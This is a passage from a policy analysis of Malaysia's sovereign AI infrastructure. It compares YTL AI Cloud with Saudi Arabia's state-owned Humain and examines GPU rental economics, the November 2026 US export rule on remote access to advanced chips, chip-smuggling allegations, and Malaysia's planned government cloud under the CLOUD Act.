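The clearest contrast with YTL is Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), set up in May 2025. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco, which the Saudi state also controls, completed its purchase of 49% in November 2026 and agreed to put in about US$2.6 billion in cash that year, while PIF kept 51%. A week later the National Infrastructure Fund, another state body, agreed to provide US$667 million for GPUs, substations and grid connections, according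 to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Middle East AI News reports that the Ministry of Commerce uses Humain's cloud, so the government is also a customer.

Ownership changes who can decide on access. If Saudi ministers want a university or hospital to have GPUs, they can work through the majority shareholder. Malaysian ministers have to buy computing time from YTL, persuade it or change the law. Malaysia's advice to data centre operators about the seven blacklisted companies is about as far as a government can go quickly with companies it doesn't own. But under state ownership, a user the government dislikes has little chance of appeal, because the same government owns the machines and makes the rules.

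The Saudi state can also create demand for its data centres by investing in potential customers. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said its planned US$10 billion venture fund would invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the country (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*). Humain had already led a US$900 million funding round for Luma AI, an American video start-up that became the first customer of Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco. YTL can cut its rents, but it has no sovereign wealth fund to buy shares in its tenants.

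Yet Humain has not reserved its machines for Saudis. EconoTimes, citing The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), reports that of the 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems in the October plan, 50 are for an unnamed American customer and 20 are for Humain's own cloud. Humain's Nvidia cloud is due to reach about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, so the American customer would get more capacity than all the cloud's users combined. YTL's campus also has American tenants. PIF could order a different split, but it also wants Humain to earn money, and Humain says it aims to become a leading exporter of AI.

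A rough calculation helps to explain why both owners look abroad. Speedmatrix's 2025 order for GB300 racks works out at about US$45,000 a GPU, if its "modules" were whole racks. Suppose an owner wants to recover that over five years with an annual return *r*. The yearly payment it needs is

45,000 × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻⁵)

and dividing this by the hours rented in a year gives the lowest workable price for an hour, before electricity, buildings and staff.

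| Return the owner wants | GPU rented 80% of the time | GPU rented 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | US$1.69 | US$2.71 |
| 3% a year | US$1.40 | US$2.24 |

A state owner that accepts a 3% return could charge about a sixth less than a private owner that wants 10%, but idle machines affect the price more. If the state kept its GPUs for local users who filled them only half the time, it would have to charge more than a private owner with busy machines, or cover the difference from the budget. Middle East AI News reports that more than 90% of Humain's cluster is in use, so Humain doesn't have this problem for now, though the figure comes from the company. The announcements don't indicate that Humain charges Saudi users less than the market price.

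The contrast may fade. Hancock reports that PIF wants its companies to rely less on state money, and that Humain is preparing to go public, aiming for 2029. New shareholders will want returns closer to those in the top row of the table.

Outside investors may also help Gulf AI companies get American chips. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain and G42, its state-backed counterpart in the United Arab Emirates, want foreign capital partly to keep their access to American technology. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, which would end the state's control of its national AI company.

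### After the announcements

Humain started either later or smaller than it had planned. In 2025 it was building sites of up to 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam, due to open in early 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the US government approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain in November 2025, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The Saudi Gazette reported that the first shipment arrived shortly before the new year. The 35 megawatts now due by mid-2027 are well below the capacity planned for the two sites, although the sites could also house machines outside Humain's cloud. Both Vera Rubin projects still depend on final agreements.

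Data centres in the Gulf also face a risk of attack that those in Johor currently don't. In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Humain has said the war between the United States and Iran has not changed its timetable.

In Thailand, the trouble is alleged smuggling. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged US$2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). In May, Bloomberg's sources identified the company as OBON, a Bangkok firm and public partner in Thailand's national AI strategy, according to The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026).

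OBON had said in 2024 that it was launching Siam AI. Ratanaphon told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he started Siam AI and that his company "is not involved in this", according to The American Bazaar. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that Alibaba, which the sources named as one of the final customers, denied involvement. The allegations give American officials a reason to look harder at Siam AI's future orders, though they don't show wrongdoing by the company.

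Supply has been the most immediate problem since late November. Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a Reuters report that cites the Financial Times. A new US licence requirement had taken effect the week before, and it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

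Machines already installed can keep running, so the halt most affects the largest plans. Zankore needs well over a thousand racks by mid-2027 to meet its first target, and Indosat can't get them from its Qatari investor or the Indonesian government. FPT's machines are in Vietnam and Japan, which are not among the four countries.

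## Does sovereign AI make Malaysia less dependent on the United States, or more?

Malaysia has more locally owned AI infrastructure than it had in 2023, but it now needs American permission to add more. Whether that makes the country more dependent is partly a question of what it would have done otherwise. Without YTL's cluster, Malaysian ministries and companies would probably have rented Nvidia chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and American companies would have controlled both the machines and the service.

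### What the critics object to

Nvidia and the large cloud companies are selling "sovereignty as a service", according to Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race*. A customer has to keep paying for a service, and the seller can withdraw it. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, which surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, is less dismissive. It found that these products can give a country more control over computing infrastructure, data and local versions of models, but often "reconfigure" its dependence.

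That describes Johor fairly well. YTL can serve Malaysian customers without an American cloud company, but it depends on Nvidia instead.

YTL will also have to keep buying racks. Its promised 214 racks would cost about US$685 million at the roughly US$3.2 million a rack that Speedmatrix recorded in 2025. Replacing them every five years would cost about US$137 million a year, most of it going to foreign suppliers. New racks are faster, so YTL could buy fewer, but its cluster would then shrink relative to everyone else's.

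Nvidia also restricts whom its partners may serve, whereas a turbine maker doesn't usually tell a power company which factories it may supply. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Nvidia makes its partners collect information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the same limit as a requirement that at least 51% of revenue come from outside China.

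*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the present contest with the fight for sovereign oil. Oil states had a strong position when they renegotiated because they owned something that foreign companies couldn't easily get elsewhere. Malaysia is in a weaker position because it offers land and electricity, which its neighbours also have, and imports the chips, which are scarce.

An executive at a Malaysian investment bank that finances data centres told Teoh that demand was still strong, but that if the GPUs can't come in, "you can't even offer any compute".

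### Whose land, whose company, whose chips

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) tried to measure such dependence. They divided compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI computing sits on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They examined nine leading public cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market.

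ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips, spread across only 33 countries. Just 24 of those countries had equipment suited to training models.

Their three levels make it easier to compare the choices of, say, a Malaysian ministry that wants to run a chatbot:

| Where the chatbot runs | Territory | Owner of the machines | Chips |
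|---|---|---|---|
| YTL AI Cloud | Malaysia | Malaysian | American |
| An American cloud company's site in Malaysia | Malaysia | American | American |
| An American cloud company's site in Singapore | Singapore | American | American |

YTL improves Malaysia's position on ownership and, compared with the Singapore site, on territory, but it doesn't change Malaysia's position on chips. The study doesn't show how large the improvement is, because its nine providers don't include national neoclouds such as YTL AI Cloud. Counting regions also gives a site with a few hundred GPUs the same weight as one with tens of thousands.

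### The US rule of November 2026

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia chip could often rent one in Johor. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through a cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, and that these contracts were legal.

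BIS changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November that contains two licence requirements that matter to Malaysia.

One US export rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

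The other depends on how the chips are used and applies worldwide. It covers chips for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), added up across one data centre or several linked ones.

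A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. YTL's figure of 1.4 exaflops for a GB200 rack assumes that the chips can skip many multiplications by zero. TPP leaves out that shortcut, which brings the rack down to about 0.72 exaflops, or 720,000 trillion 4-bit calculations a second:

- 720,000 × 4 = 2.88 million TPP a rack
- 12 million ÷ 2.88 million ≈ 4.2 racks

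A fifth rack takes an operator over the threshold, so if YTL AI Cloud had all 214 racks, it could offer Chinese companies four of them, or about 2%, without a licence under this part of the rule.

Whoever ships or transfers new chips must apply for the licence. But a licence can also become necessary years after the chips arrive, if the data centre starts providing that much computing power to Chinese companies. BIS then requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to apply. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if that party took no part in the original purchase. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case.

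For operators in Malaysia, the main cases look like this:

| Case | New licence needed? |
|---|---|
| YTL AI Cloud imports racks for Malaysian users | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American cloud company imports the same racks | No, if the exporter files the reports |
| YTL AI Cloud keeps serving Malaysians on installed racks | No |
| An operator rents five installed GB200 racks to a Chinese company to train a model | Yes, because of the use |
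| The Chinese company uses them only to recommend products in its shopping app | No; commercial recommender systems are exempt |

In the first two rows, a Malaysian company needs a licence to bring in racks that an American tenant could install on the same campus without one. The rule therefore favours foreign owners over the local company that Nvidia promotes as a sovereign partner, which weakens the case for local ownership as a route to independence.

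YTL says the rule on remote access doesn't affect its colocation business. This is plausible where a tenant owns the machines and sells the computing power, since the tenant would naturally be the one to apply. But BIS refers to the owner or operator of a data centre, which is vague enough that a careful landlord would want legal advice. Even if only the tenant must apply, the landlord loses rent if BIS refuses.

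BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. A Malaysian minister who wanted to ignore the rule would have to consider the effect on exporters that have nothing to do with AI.

### Malaysia's response and the banks

Malaysia accepted the rule. On 18 November, the day before it took effect, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His ministry later took the same approach to the companies on the Entity List.

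The Malaysian government's own controls were light. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, though since July 2025 it has required permits for American ones to leave the country. Teoh reports that data centres do not have to disclose their end users. People in the industry estimated that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market. If that is roughly right, Malaysia had allowed a large business that relied on a gap in American law to grow without officially knowing who its customers were.

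Banking executives told Teoh that by 13 November, before the rule appeared, about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power lost RM5.5 billion that week, an eighth of its market value. The loss equalled more than half of what the company said it had invested in AI by mid-2025. The scandal around Nvidia and Megaspeed was also in the news, so the fall reflects fear of both the rule and the scandal.

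Lenders seem to have become more selective since the rule, but they don't seem to have left. Samuel Tan, a property consultant quoted by Mustaffa (2026) in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, said projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble finding money. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also identified these projects as particularly exposed. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project was much gloomier, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen", but this is one anonymous person's guess, made within days of the rule. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that members of Congress want to add more controls to the annual defence bill.

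Data centres made up 0.4% of Malaysia's approved investments in 2021 and 43.9% in the first half of 2026, by Teoh's figures. American chip policy now affects construction, electricity sales and bank lending in Malaysia, not only computing. But this exposure comes mostly from the wider boom in data centres for foreign users. YTL's promised supercomputer, at about 26 megawatts, would be a small part of that boom.

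### The Huawei announcement

In May 2025 Malaysia briefly appeared to have a Chinese alternative. Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, said on 19 May that the country would be the first to deploy Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a national scale. A local company, Skyvast, was to install 3,000 of them by 2026.

The next day, Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei without explaining why, Bloomberg reported. The trade ministry then called the project a private initiative that the government had not developed or endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

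Less than a week before Teo's speech, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export controls. Malaysian officials quickly distanced themselves from the project, though it involved only 3,000 chips, and the timing suggests that they did so to protect the country's access to Nvidia. It is also possible that Teo, a deputy minister, had presented a private company's plan as national policy and that her colleagues corrected her. The Malaysian government has never publicly attributed the retraction to American pressure.

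Huawei has since shelved the global launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026), which also makes the option less realistic. Switching to Huawei would have replaced one foreign supplier with another, although having both might have improved Malaysia's bargaining position.

### What the defenders can answer

Serious defenders of sovereign AI don't promise full independence. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, "no country can claim complete self-sufficiency" in AI. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. Brookings (2026) recommends that countries aim for managed interdependence by mapping their dependencies layer by layer, buying from several suppliers and insisting on technical standards that let them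 move work between systems.

By that standard, where YTL's chips come from matters less than what Malaysia could still do if deliveries stopped. It could keep using the racks it already has. Nvidia's halt in late November applied to new shipments, and BIS had said in May 2026 that data centres did not have to stop using or servicing chips that might have reached them without the required licence (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, 2026). If Washington was willing to let even those chips keep running, a properly licensed rack that serves a Malaysian university looks fairly safe.

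But that guidance applied only "until further notice", and the November rule regulates the use of some installed chips. A cluster cut off from its supplier would also decline slowly, as parts failed and new versions of CUDA stopped supporting old GPUs. Malaysia would have some years to adapt, which is valuable, though perhaps less than "sovereign" implies.

Storing data with YTL can make it less exposed to American courts. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, those courts can order American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. YTL has no American parent, so a ministry that keeps records on YTL's machines avoids the most direct route for such an order. Amazon couldn't offer the same protection just by building in Malaysia. The argument is strong, though it is based on the text of the law rather than a record of refused orders. The November rule weakens it slightly,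 because YTL may have to investigate who owns its customers and tell American officials what it finds, even if the customers' data stay private.

Despite YTL's own dependence on the United States, renting from a foreign cloud company may leave a customer with less control than using a local operator. Reuters reported that in July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from email and other services after the European Union put sanctions on it, then restored them after Nayara went to court. India had not imposed those sanctions. A local operator might have resisted for longer, since the Indian government could have told it to maintain service. However, the case involved office software rather than GPUs.

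There is less evidence that the Johor project has built up skills and local services. ILMU gives Malaysians a local chatbot, but its first version predates the Blackwell site. Running a large cluster should teach engineers skills that renting one doesn't, though how much this helps Malaysia depends on which skills they learn. Engineers who can manage power, cooling and storage could work with any supplier's chips, but training them mainly in CUDA would give Malaysia another reason to stay with Nvidia.

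### The government's own cloud

The Malaysian government is also planning a "sovereign AI cloud" separate from YTL AI Cloud. It announced the project in its 2026 budget with RM2 billion (about US$486 million), and said it wanted to protect classified information and personal data from foreign laws. On 18 November 2026, the day before the chip rule took effect, Malaysia and the United States announced that they would cooperate on the project. The United States offered US$50 million, roughly a tenth of what Malaysia had budgeted for it, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026).

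By Huang's estimate of US$60 billion a gigawatt, RM2 billion would pay for about 8 megawatts of AI data centre, less than a third of what YTL's promised supercomputer would need. That could be enough to run government chatbots and document searches, but not to compete with leading laboratories. Some of the money would also go to ordinary servers and storage.

Malaysia's communications regulator said the country would decide the design, procurement and operation of the cloud. The infrastructure and data would stay in Malaysia, under its law and in its "possession, custody and control". The CLOUD Act uses almost the same phrase to define which data an American provider must produce, so the regulator probably chose it with American law in mind.

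The announcement also mentioned possible participation by US technology firms. If these firms only sell servers, Malaysia can keep the control it has promised. If an American company runs the cloud, holds the encryption keys or can log in remotely, a US court might decide that the company controls the data. Malaysia could reduce this risk by keeping the keys itself and giving maintenance staff only supervised access.

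The chip rule, however, creates an incentive to let American companies own the machines. If the Malaysian government or a local company owns them, the exporter needs a licence for the GPUs. If an American company owns them and uses them to provide the service, the exemption for US firms might apply and the GPUs could arrive sooner. Malaysia may therefore have to choose between getting the chips quickly and keeping its data out of reach of American courts.
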